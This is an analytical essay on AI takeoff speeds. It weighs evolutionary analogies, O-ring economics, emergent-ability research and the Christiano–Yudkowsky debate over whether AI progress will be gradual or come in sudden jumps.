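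Yudkowsky made this argument in late 2008, during a public debate with Hanson, and considered two readings of it. On one reading, general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful when its last gear is added. He thought the evidence only weakly suggested this, because a few million years is enough time for many complex changes, although the anatomy of the two brains has not diverged much. He also saw that the missing gear could not be literal, since a machine without a gear does not run and every human ancestor had a working brain.

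Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) sets out the other reading, a cascade in which each improvement made the next one easier to find or more valuable. He guessed at the sequence. Perhaps modelling other individuals led to better modelling of oneself, which supported the kind of recursion that language needs. Language may then have made politics possible, where people who could outwit others did better, and wit became attractive to mates. On this account, selection need not have sped up at any point, because one easily found improvement led to another.

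Neither reading makes human evolution an example of a gap with no returns, but the two have different consequences for AI. In a cascade, every step brings a benefit, and the benefits grow as the steps accumulate. That is evidence for fast, continuous progress, which the gradual model allows. The last-gear reading predicts a jump, but it does not require a stall beforehand, because selection would not have kept the earlier parts unless they were useful for something else.

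Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that the decisive change was one of motivation, such as greater curiosity, which put existing brainpower to new uses. In that case he would expect no similar jump in AI, since programmers could direct a system to useful work from the start.

### Brain size

The most obvious physical difference between humans and other apes is brain size. Yudkowsky put the human brain at about three times the size of the brain of a typical primate of the same body weight. Natural selection kept enlarging it over roughly five million years. He inferred that returns on processing power do not collapse as intelligence approaches the human level, at least if the brain's organisation improves as well. If tripling the brain's size had brought only a trivial gain, selection would have been unlikely to favour the extra tissue.

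He also warned that such comparisons can easily mislead. Four chimpanzees together do not match one human, so he thought better brain organisation had probably mattered far more than brain volume. But an AI might acquire thousands of times more hardware almost at once, whereas hominid brains took millions of years to grow a few times larger. He therefore thought five million years of brain growth was no guide to how fast AI could grow.

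AI Impacts considers a version of the argument that starts from differences among people. Brain size correlates somewhat with intelligence, and modest differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in rare achievements, such as new theories in physics. A much larger artificial "brain" might therefore perform far better still. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware were so well worth its price, developers would already be buying a great deal of it. A jump would follow only if developers suddenly became able to use more hardware. Training compute has grown steadily, which fits this answer well, since developers have not left a large stock of hardware idle.

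AI Impacts finds the brain-size argument weak but considers the question open. It wants to know how far individual humans surpass apes on particular mental tasks, how brain size relates quantitatively to particular skills, and how much of human success comes from individual cleverness rather than from the ability to share discoveries.

### Selection for something else

In 2018, Christiano gave the most influential reply to the chimpanzee argument. He argued that natural selection among chimpanzees does not primarily favour technology, science or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee succeeds by finding food, mates and allies. Selection had therefore done little to improve the abilities that made humans dominant, so simple changes could improve them greatly once they began to matter. The wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument* credits the name of Christiano's argument to Richard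 Ngo, an AI researcher who examined it in 2020.

Although human intelligence has turned out to be extremely good for fitness, Christiano argues that selection could not favour it for benefits that would only reach an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even though the group may gain enormously. A quantity under selection tends to change continuously, while one not under selection can change very fast. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise without large jumps.

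AI Impacts similarly replies that it is unclear whether early humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids at achieving short-term physical and social success. If they were not, long selection for the things humans are good at should be able to produce human-like creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that are somewhat worse at them. Nobody has bred such creatures, and doing so would take far too long.

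The citrate experiment lends some support to Christiano's reply. Selection in the broth favored growth, and using citrate happened to be one way to grow. Biologists singled out citrate use as the important trait because of its large later effects, much as people now single out technology when they look back on the hominids.

Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, argues that the reply holds only if simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to their systems. He put the probability of the first condition at 50 percent and the second at 30 percent, and described the numbers as very rough. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is 15 percent.

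Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained to a commenter that his post rebuts a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that each additional layer makes it less certain that the argument still concerns the right thing. He calls Christiano's reply "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing".

### The part that culture played

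*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains that culture made such a difference because humans pass a fraction of what they have learned to the next generation, which can add to it. In most species, what animals learn during their lives dies with them, and only genetic changes carry over.

In a simple model, each generation discovers one new skill and copies a fraction p of the skills it inherits. The stock of skills then settles at 1/(1 − p), which is one skill at p = 0, two at p = 0.5, ten at p = 0.9 and a hundred at p = 0.99. Every improvement in copying adds skills, so the path contains no gap, but most of the benefit comes as p approaches 1. If the brain tissue needed for copying reduces fitness by more than one skill adds, fitness stays below its starting level until p is past 0.5, and the path does contain a gap.

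Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland that support this picture. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 percent doubles the expected number of times it is passed on before someone gets it wrong. Culture might therefore be of little use to animals that lack the memory or social skill to copy accurately, but become very useful soon after they can. Ngo put a 40 percent probability on this being the main reason other species have so little culture, and another 15 percent on cultural skills being too complex to evolve without strong mental abilities already in place. Both explanations would favour a rapid rise in AI, because the sharp increase would come from the abilities themselves, regardless of selection pressure.

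The remaining 45 percent went to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. But altruism faced similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. Ngo finds it hard to see why a valuable early form of culture could not have done the same. Still, he can easily imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

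The culture explanation also gives a reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human jump. Early humans gained so much from culture because nearly everything their predecessors learned had been lost. AI research has had this benefit from the start, since models learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries, and developers reuse the code, data and methods behind each model in the next. AI could still lack some other ability that brings most of its benefits only once it is nearly complete.

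### Whether developers know what to select for

Of Ngo's two estimates, the 30 percent matters more for AI because it concerns developers rather than apes. He suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could give chimpanzees such an advantage. AI researchers have made comparable mistakes. They dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in their book *Perceptrons*.

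He also points out that in modern AI systems an optimising process sets the network's parameters, and researchers choose only what that process rewards. They may be unable to specify the ability they want, so they train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, as they did with the language model GPT-3. The most valuable abilities would then be by-products of training, as human technology was a by-product of hominid evolution, and by-products can change abruptly.

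A commenter on Ngo's post replied that Christiano's argument does not depend on developers being clever. Even if people searched as clumsily as natural selection does, they would judge each AI system by its usefulness, so usefulness would rise continuously. This seems right about the choice between finished systems, since developers test many abilities and notice when one improves. It is less convincing about what happens inside a training run, because developers can keep a useful ability once it appears but cannot select for one that has not appeared yet and that no test measures.

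### What carries over to engineers

Both experiments include direct comparisons between blind search and engineering. Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program by hand that performs EQU, the function that none of their 50 populations found without intermediate rewards. The evolved programs also had to copy themselves, which the handwritten one could not do. Lenski and colleagues could write it because they knew what EQU was and could work through the logic before running anything. A programmer can write the second half of a program even if the first half is useless on its own. A company can likewise pay for a long project that earns nothing until it is finished, if its investors are patient enough.

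Engineers can also move parts from one design to another. Neither the digital organisms nor the bacteria had sex, so one lineage could not acquire useful mutations from another. Lenski and colleagues suggest that sex might speed up the evolution of complex features by combining functions from different lineages. Blount and colleagues put many copies of the evolved citrate arrangement into the original ancestor, which then grew on citrate, but poorly, because it lacked the preparatory mutations. A part moved between engineered designs may likewise work poorly if the new design lacks the changes it depends on.

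AI also has an easier path because, as Ngo observes, people can supply whatever abilities a system lacks, whereas an organism must be well-rounded to survive in nature. An animal with superb memory but poor eyesight may starve, while a program with similarly uneven abilities can be a successful product. Some steps that would bring no benefit to an animal are therefore profitable for a developer.

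But AI training is still a search by small steps, and it can get stuck much as the digital organisms did. If a system is rewarded only for completing a task and never completes it, training has no success to reinforce. Researchers can add rewards for partial progress if they know what it looks like. They knew this for EQU because the simpler logic functions are easy to list, but they may not know it for abilities beyond those of any human.

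The evolutionary record also makes searches seem to succeed more often than they do. Even with every reward in place, 27 of the 50 digital populations never evolved EQU, and eleven of the twelve bacterial populations had not evolved the ability to use citrate after 30 years. Biologists know about these failures because they ran the experiments. Nobody can inspect the planets where evolution stopped short of intelligence, and no observers could have arisen there to report it. Human existence is therefore only weak evidence that human intelligence was easy to evolve.

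Developers at least have the human brain as a working example of general intelligence, which evolution did not have. The brain would help them most with a gap below the human level, since it isn't an example of anything above that level. Even there, Ngo notes, researchers have made little progress in understanding how or why human intelligence works. The biologists, by contrast, could transplant the citrate arrangement because they had found the 2,933 DNA letters that mattered.

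## When better parts bring nothing until the last part works

For 110 steps, the digital organisms in the traced population could not perform EQU, although the parts it needed were evolving. An AI system can likewise improve steadily at every stage of a task with many stages and still fail the task, because every stage must succeed.

On a task with 100 such steps, raising reliability per step by less than five percentage points can take a system from almost certain failure to probable success. If the system gets each step right with probability p, however the other steps went, it completes the whole task with probability p^100. At 95 percent reliability per step, it succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

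In the following table, each row has half the error rate of the row above it.

| Errors per 100 steps | Chance of completing all 100 steps | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 5 | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 2.5 | 8% | 27 steps |
| 1.25 | 28% | 55 steps |
| 0.625 | 53% | 111 steps |
| 0.3125 | 73% | 221 steps |

Success on the 100-step task barely changes at first and then climbs steeply, even though the length of the longest task doubles with every row. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) analyses this relationship and points out that measuring accuracy on single steps can mislead in the opposite direction. To go from 4 steps to 8, a system must raise its single-step accuracy from 84.1 to 91.7 percent. The next doubling takes it only to 95.8 percent and the one after that to 97.9 percent. Progress seems to be slowing because each gain in accuracy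 is smaller than the last, but the task length keeps doubling.

Real language models don't fit the formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that their accuracy changes during a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes. If a system with a 5 percent error rate learns to notice and repair nine errors in ten, its error rate falls to 0.5 percent, and its chance of completing the 100 steps rises from 0.6 to 61 percent. That would be a jump if the system learned to check its work all at once. If it first learned to repair half its errors and later three quarters, its chance would rise to 8 percent and then 28 percent before reaching 61.

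### O-rings and missing parts

The standard economic model for work of this kind comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993). The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made its O-rings malfunction. In the model, each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and output is proportional to the product of all the qualities. Quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for the lack of one good chef by hiring two mediocre ones.

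The return on improving one part is therefore proportional to the product of all the others' success rates. If the other 99 parts each work 95 percent of the time, raising the remaining one from 95 to 100 percent adds 0.03 percentage points to the success rate of the whole. If the others each work 99.9 percent of the time, the same improvement adds 4.5 points, about 145 times as much.

These low returns are still above zero. In the O-ring model, returns fall to zero only when a part is missing altogether. If just one is missing, improving the other parts brings nothing, but building the missing one brings a return at once. The model produces a true gap when at least two parts are missing and nothing else can substitute for them, because then work on any single part brings no return, as with the two mutations that were useless alone.

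### People as the missing parts

Something else can usually fill in for the parts that don't work yet. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a person needs an hour for each. An AI system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would almost never finish the task alone. But if the person spends six minutes checking each step and redoes the five that fail, the job takes 15 hours instead of 100. With an 80 percent reliable system it takes 30 hours, and with a 50 percent reliable one it takes 60. Above 10 percent, each extra percentage point of reliability saves an hour, so improvements are useful long before the system can reliably finish the task alone.

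AI Impacts argues that self-driving cars will bring no jump in navigation, because computers became good at it long before they could drive, and drivers were already using them for it. An AI system can also use other software for a skill it lacks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AGI is not a milestone* that language models are at best mediocre at chess, but that a model with internet access can download a chess program and use it.

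Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a person's contribution can improve as machines take over other tasks. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, so when a machine takes one task, the worker has more time for the rest. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the next, and a firm may have to automate several together before automation pays off, even if the machines improve smoothly.

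The argument from human help fails where the machine's main advantage is speed. AI Impacts concedes that if a computer is fast but cannot drive safely, a human who steers instead cannot use its speed. In the 100-step example, the person needs ten hours for checking, however fast the AI works. If the AI needs ten minutes, the job shrinks from ten hours to ten minutes as soon as the person stops checking, a sixtyfold jump in speed even though reliability rose smoothly. Such a jump would matter a great deal in AI research, where the time each round takes helps determine how fast progress compounds.

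In many jobs, however, people can gradually check less of the AI's work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who finds data, analyses it and drafts a report. The data scientist can check the AI's output after every step, or let the AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and check only the last output. Checking a chain takes no longer than checking a single step, but a longer chain fails more often.

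A small example shows the effect. Two steps take 30 minutes each by hand. Each attempt by the AI costs the person 10 minutes of instructing and checking, whether it covers one step or both, and the AI repeats a failed attempt until it succeeds. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| AI's success rate per step | Quickest arrangement | Person's expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Both steps by hand | 60 minutes |
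| 40% | AI does both, with a check after each | 50 minutes |
| 60% | AI does both as a chain, with one check | 28 minutes |
| 80% | AI does both as a chain, with one check | 16 minutes |

Until the success rate reaches one third, better AI saves no time, because doing the work by hand is still quicker. Above 50 percent, the chain is quicker than separate checks. At each switching point the old and new arrangements take equally long, so the person's time never drops suddenly, even at the end of the stretch with no returns. The division of work does change abruptly, and so does the value of the next improvement. An extra point of reliability saves twice as much time just above 50 percent as it does just below.

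As Demirer and colleagues expected, the tasks that AI carries out in their data come in consecutive blocks far more often than chance would produce, and a given kind of step is more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it do. A language model had to supply the order of the tasks in one of their two datasets, but business processes whose order practitioners had documented gave similar results. This is good evidence that chains matter. The data are a snapshot, though, so they don't show any firm's output staying flat and then rising as AI improved.

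A driver has to steer continuously, while a data scientist can space out checks. A sudden gain in speed is therefore most likely in work that needs a person's constant attention or legally requires a person's approval at every step.

Across a whole economy, the slow steps delay the large gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these weak links. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They attribute the gains from past automation mainly to shifting tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. Jones also warns that weak links may make AI dangerous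 sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system long before it could run a bank.

### Uneven skills and high starting points

To replace a person completely, a system needs at least the minimum ability in every skill the job requires. By the time it reaches that minimum in the last skill, it may be far above it in the others. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Safety for cyclists could then improve suddenly when the cars become common. Similarly, the first AI that can do everything a person can do might do most of it much better. Gaining the last skill would put this overhang of ability to use all at once.

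AI Impacts replies that new kinds of process often replace old ones, yet large jumps are still rare. People can also use many of the finished skills before the last one arrives, as drivers do with navigation. Jumps of this kind are therefore unlikely in general, but AI Impacts allows that there could be special reasons to expect one from AGI. Extremely uneven abilities could be such a reason. Demirer and colleagues describe the abilities of current AI as "broad but jagged", varying sharply even between adjacent steps of the same job. A jump would also require the last skill to arrive suddenly. If it improves gradually, each improvement is worth a great deal because everything else already works, so developers have a strong motive to look for it.

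AI Impacts says a new technology "starts high" if its first version already scores well on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and its builders did not have to make a tiny one first. AI Impacts doubts that AGI will start high on an important measure, because such a measure nearly always belongs to a broader one on which people have already made progress. For example, if AGI suddenly had a trait that could transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would also jump, and people have long measured profit. AI Impacts knows of no general tendency for the most valuable technologies to begin with the biggest jumps.

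As further evidence, AI Impacts observes that humans are a working but limited form of general intelligence. But a person of modest ability has every part in working order, so this shows only that a weaker version of a complete mind can function. The worry about useless intermediates concerns incomplete minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that any capability threshold has special significance. When they wrote in 2025, some commentators were already calling OpenAI's model o3 a form of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, unlike the atomic bomb, AGI will not be recognised as soon as it is built or have immediate effects. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies will need to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and will do so at different times in different industries.

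If a thousand jobs each have a sharp threshold that AI must reach before it is useful, and AI reaches those thresholds at scattered times, the total benefit rises smoothly. It would jump only if many jobs depended on the same missing ability. Learning new skills from experience may be such an ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that a system built like o3 cannot do it without further training. They still expect slow adoption to spread out the effects. But an AI company that uses its own system for research doesn't have to wait for other industries to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might bring "some discontinuities in impact", and they recommend early warning systems for it.

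### The dispute over emergent abilities

We have so far assumed that the components improve smoothly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains in language models are real or come from how the tests are scored.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 10^23.

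One case looked for a time like a gap that needed a new idea. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of understanding what words mean. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture might be responsible and proposed trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM without that change, using about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance. Another case resembles a fitness valley. Training on instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, so a laboratory that tried the technique only on small models would have dropped it.

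Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the leaps come from the researcher's choice of metric. The arithmetic is the same as in the 100-step task. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 30 to 60 to 90 percent as the model grows. The chance of getting all four right goes from 0.8 to 13 to 66 percent, which looks like a sudden leap, but the average number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.8 to 1.6 to 0.4. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems with metrics that give credit for partly correct answers, and found that larger models got steadily more digits right. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think this fully explained away emergence.

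The two sides disagreed less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six of the tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They also noted that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and that they could not predict from the loss curves when a jump would come. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the arithmetic case convincingly. But an accountant has no use for a total with three correct digits out of four, so usefulness may still jump where their metric rises smoothly.

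### Leaps that survive a change of metric

More recent research has looked for jumps that remain under a continuous metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that some do, though continuous metrics smooth out others.

Some of the best evidence comes from training the same model many times with different random seeds, which set its starting parameters and the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters according to whether they could add the longer numbers. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A laboratory that trained only one model at each size could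 therefore see a jump simply because one model fell into the failing cluster and the next size up fell into the successful one.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained. Two clusters also appeared on the multiple-choice exam MMLU when the researchers reset the last layers of a small language model in 80 different ways and retrained it each time. One group of models never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while the other scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. In these experiments, individual models therefore either had a skill or lacked it. But the models were small or partly reset, because training a large model hundreds of times costs too much.

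A few thresholds were sharp for every seed. No model in the addition experiment could handle longer numbers until it had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head selects which earlier words or symbols a model draws on.) Most models succeeded only at sizes well above these minimums. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar case, a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, and presents it as a strong counterexample to the mirage view. It is a counterexample for that particular problem, but if easier versions need fewer layers, a test that mixes difficulties would show progress with each added layer.

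In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined individual training runs for models of five sizes, with ten random seeds per size. On one task, which was to continue a string that had appeared earlier in the text, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. These versions were 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1 percent of the run. It happened at a different time for each seed, and earlier on average in larger models.

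The cause was a small O-ring problem. To continue the string, a model needs both an attention head that looks at the previous symbol and another that copies. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the ability.

They also trained models on an artificial task that contains a true gap. The input is a row of 16 cells, each 0 or 1, and each output cell is 1 if an odd number of three particular input cells are 1. A model that has found two of the three cells still guesses right only half the time, because the third cell can always reverse the answer. No way of scoring its answers can detect this partial knowledge. The model's loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever it learned which three cells determined one more output. When the researchers biased its attention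 towards the right cells, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. With 32 cells and rules that used a moderate share of them, it never learned the task without this help.

Neural network training does have gaps with no returns, and changing the metric doesn't remove them. But each known gap affects only one skill. A language model learns many skills at different times, which is probably why its total loss falls smoothly even though individual skills appear suddenly. A gap in the path to superintelligence would have to affect many valuable skills at once.

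### Which scales matter

Even whether progress is steady or accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same programs have therefore improved exponentially when measured in odds, and their chance of beating one fixed opponent has followed an S-shaped curve.

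| Elo points relative to the opponent | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Against that opponent, the program seems to improve most in the middle of the table and very little at either end, though it gains 400 points every time. Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a system's average time between failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100 percent. He compares METR's time horizon to such a measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite, but the system might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning as it works.

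If a score doesn't change, its logarithm and the corresponding odds don't change either. A return of exactly zero is therefore zero on all of these scales, though a low return on one may look high on another. Unlike these changes of scale, a pass mark discards information. It can make steady progress look like no progress followed by a sudden jump, and nobody can recover the steady progress from the pass rate alone.

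The most important measure for choosing between the gradual and the gap model is how useful a system is, in money or hours saved, to the people who pay for the next step. A system that would fail alone can still show progress on this measure, because a buyer with staff to check its output may profit from it. The other measure that matters directly is how much a system speeds up the research behind its successor. Human help adds less here as research gets faster, because human checking eventually limits the pace. Exam scores, Elo ratings and time horizons are useful as evidence about these two measures.

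Loss and scores for partial success matter because they guide the search. If they improve while usefulness stays flat, developers can see that they are getting closer, and they mainly need money and patience. If these measures are flat too, as for the model that has found two of its three cells, neither the developers nor the training process has a signal to distinguish a step forward from a step back. The developers then need luck or an insight about where to look.

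## Whether competition fills gaps before a jump can form

When a company can't tell whether its research is getting closer to an advance, rivals are usually trying other approaches, and each would profit from selling any partial success. If a useful system is possible between today's best AI and the next big advance, someone will probably build it, so progress may stay gradual even if many companies get stuck.

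In his debates with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that small improvements accumulate across a whole economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano's version of the argument depends more than Hanson's on what people will pay for.

### The slightly worse version

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano bases his case on two claims, that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. To turn these claims into a forecast, he must also assume that many well-funded teams are looking for anything profitable. One of them will then build the worse version first. The same reasoning applies to each weaker version, down to the systems people already have.

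He applies this to training costs as well. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about impact, because a worse version comes first only if its value falls roughly in line with its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a system would cost $10 billion and earn $100 billion. A version that costs $5 billion and earns $50 billion earns as much per dollar, and a company can have it sooner. But if the $5 billion version earns only $1 billion, it loses $4 billion, and a sensible investor waits for the full system.

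Christiano answers several arguments for a sudden takeoff by saying that an intermediate system will come first. He expects a worse AGI that improves itself slowly before one that improves itself quickly, and an AI that takes an intermediate time to deploy before one that companies can deploy almost at once. He thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considers the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view, though a weak one.

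### A gun worth a hundred times more

AI Impacts argues that competition can smooth out even a steep payoff. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, that today's guns manage 100, and that extra speed below the threshold is only slightly useful. Buyers would pay a hundred times as much for the fast gun, so manufacturers would put more effort into it, up to the point where it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The first fast gun would then be far better than the old ones but also far more expensive, so neither the maker nor the buyer would see a huge jump in value.

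Suppose an ordinary gun costs $90 to make and is worth $100 to its owner, and a fast gun is worth $10,000. A manufacturer who can make the fast gun for $9,980 does so without waiting for costs to fall. The gain per gun, which the maker and buyer share, rises only from $10 to $20.

How long value stays smooth depends on how quickly costs fall afterwards. If the fast gun becomes 10 percent cheaper in its first year, the gain per gun climbs from $20 to about $1,000. If its cost halves in six months, the gain reaches about $5,000. Forethought estimates that language models gain efficiency at about that rate. Such an increase is continuous but hardly gradual for anyone who has to adapt to it.

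The speed of the bullets jumps in any case, because manufacturers skip speeds between 100 and 500 metres a second, which hardly anyone would pay for. Competition here causes a jump in capability and brings it forward. A person facing the gun cares about the bullet's speed, not the manufacturer's margin, so the technical measure may matter more than the economic one for questions about what AI could do to people.

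AI Impacts presents the argument as theoretical and does not know how well history supports it. The argument also depends on the assumption that more money buys more speed. If no gun could exceed 100 metres a second without a propellant that nobody had thought of, the reward for reaching 500 would attract plenty of effort but would not guarantee any progress.

### AI as a growing set of services

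Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described useful intermediates in detail in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part. He did not expect it to require a single agent with its own goals. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI research would become automated task by task while people continued to decide what to build. Eventually the collection could do whatever a general AI could, including providing new services on demand.

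This extends Christiano's argument, in which the intermediate step is a worse version of the complete system. A service can be an intermediate step even if it is far better than any person at its own task, and companies can sell it before the rest of the collection exists. Later language models match this description only partly, because one model can translate, write programs and draft reports, although companies do sell it separately for each use.

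Drexler's account works if people can divide research into tasks that services take over one at a time. If many valuable tasks depend on one ability that no service has, such as learning from experience, the collection of services may keep growing without ever covering every task.

### The objections of 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay almost line by line and then debated it with him. He objected mainly to the idea that a system with most of the technology must have a good part of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10 percent as much as Amazon. He also could not think of a digital currency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew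 80 percent slower.

The prototypes were still useful to the Wrights. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* explains that they tied an engineless plane to the ground and flew it like a kite, so that they could learn to control it without dying. Nobody would have paid to fly on that plane, so a step can give its builder information without bringing in revenue. Such a step keeps a search going only while somebody is willing to pay for the information.

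Yudkowsky also doubted that investors find the right ideas in time. He understood Christiano to mean that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before someone else had spent $100 million on it. That would require a world without what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, which are important things that somebody could know but few people know yet. Yudkowsky thought the real world was full of them. He said that if markets were as far-sighted as Christiano's argument requires, vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19.

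In cryptography, for example, it wasn't clear until the 1970s that two strangers could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a practical method in 1976. Another commenter on the *Conversation* points out that Ralph Merkle had already found a much weaker method. A weaker version did come first, then, as Christiano would expect. But hardly anyone understood or liked it, and Diffie had not read it when he made his own discovery. He knew only that someone called Merkle believed such a method was possible. Britain's signals intelligence agency had also found a method and kept it secret. With at least three independent discoveries, no group was likely to stay far ahead for long, but the weak version made no money and did not lead the public to expect a strong one.

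Other participants pointed to start-ups. If large companies pursue every profitable idea, start-ups should not be able to grow rich on ideas the large ones missed, yet the venture capital industry depends on their doing so. "Many teams" is also hard to define. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wrights succeeded, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was a fairly crowded field. After any jump, someone defending the argument that competition fills gaps can define the field so narrowly that the winner had almost no competitors.

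Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that worse versions may be unprofitable even when they work. He thought a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless, because nobody will allow it on ordinary roads. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but companies wait far longer for permission to sell it. He therefore expected AI to pass through many technical stages with little effect on the economy, until a system arrived that could get around these obstacles. This gap lies in law and custom rather than in the technology, so it would not slow a company that used its own AI for research.

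### Christiano's answers

Christiano replied that new technologies usually start out worse than the old ones and need some time and work to catch up. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new technology has overtaken the old one, but in a large field investors notice earlier and put in serious money before that happens, so a forecaster can watch the new technology catching up. He expected the same of anything that might replace deep learning. He also thought the Wright Flyer fitted this pattern, because it needed a great deal of improvement before aeroplanes became important, and by then there was an aeroplane industry.

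He answered the question of boundaries by looking at spending. He estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were perhaps ten years ahead of the previous trend, and attributed this to how little anyone had invested in Go before a large laboratory took over the state of the art from individual programmers. He expected AI as a whole to be different because trillions of dollars of research would have gone into it before it transformed the world. This claim can be tested by measuring spending on the particular approach that wins. If a laboratory raises its spending on a neglected method from $10 million to $10 billion, a jump is possible no matter how much the rest of the industry spends on other methods.

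One participant suggested testing the claim about start-ups by counting the failures along with the successes. If start-ups as a group earned 100 percent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5, investors would clearly be missing something. If start-ups earned 10 percent, the occasional fortune would look like ordinary compensation for risk. This is a good test of whether investors price ideas sensibly, but even if they do, a few start-ups can still succeed enormously. As the participant on the other side pointed out, actual progress can be uneven even when expected progress is smooth.

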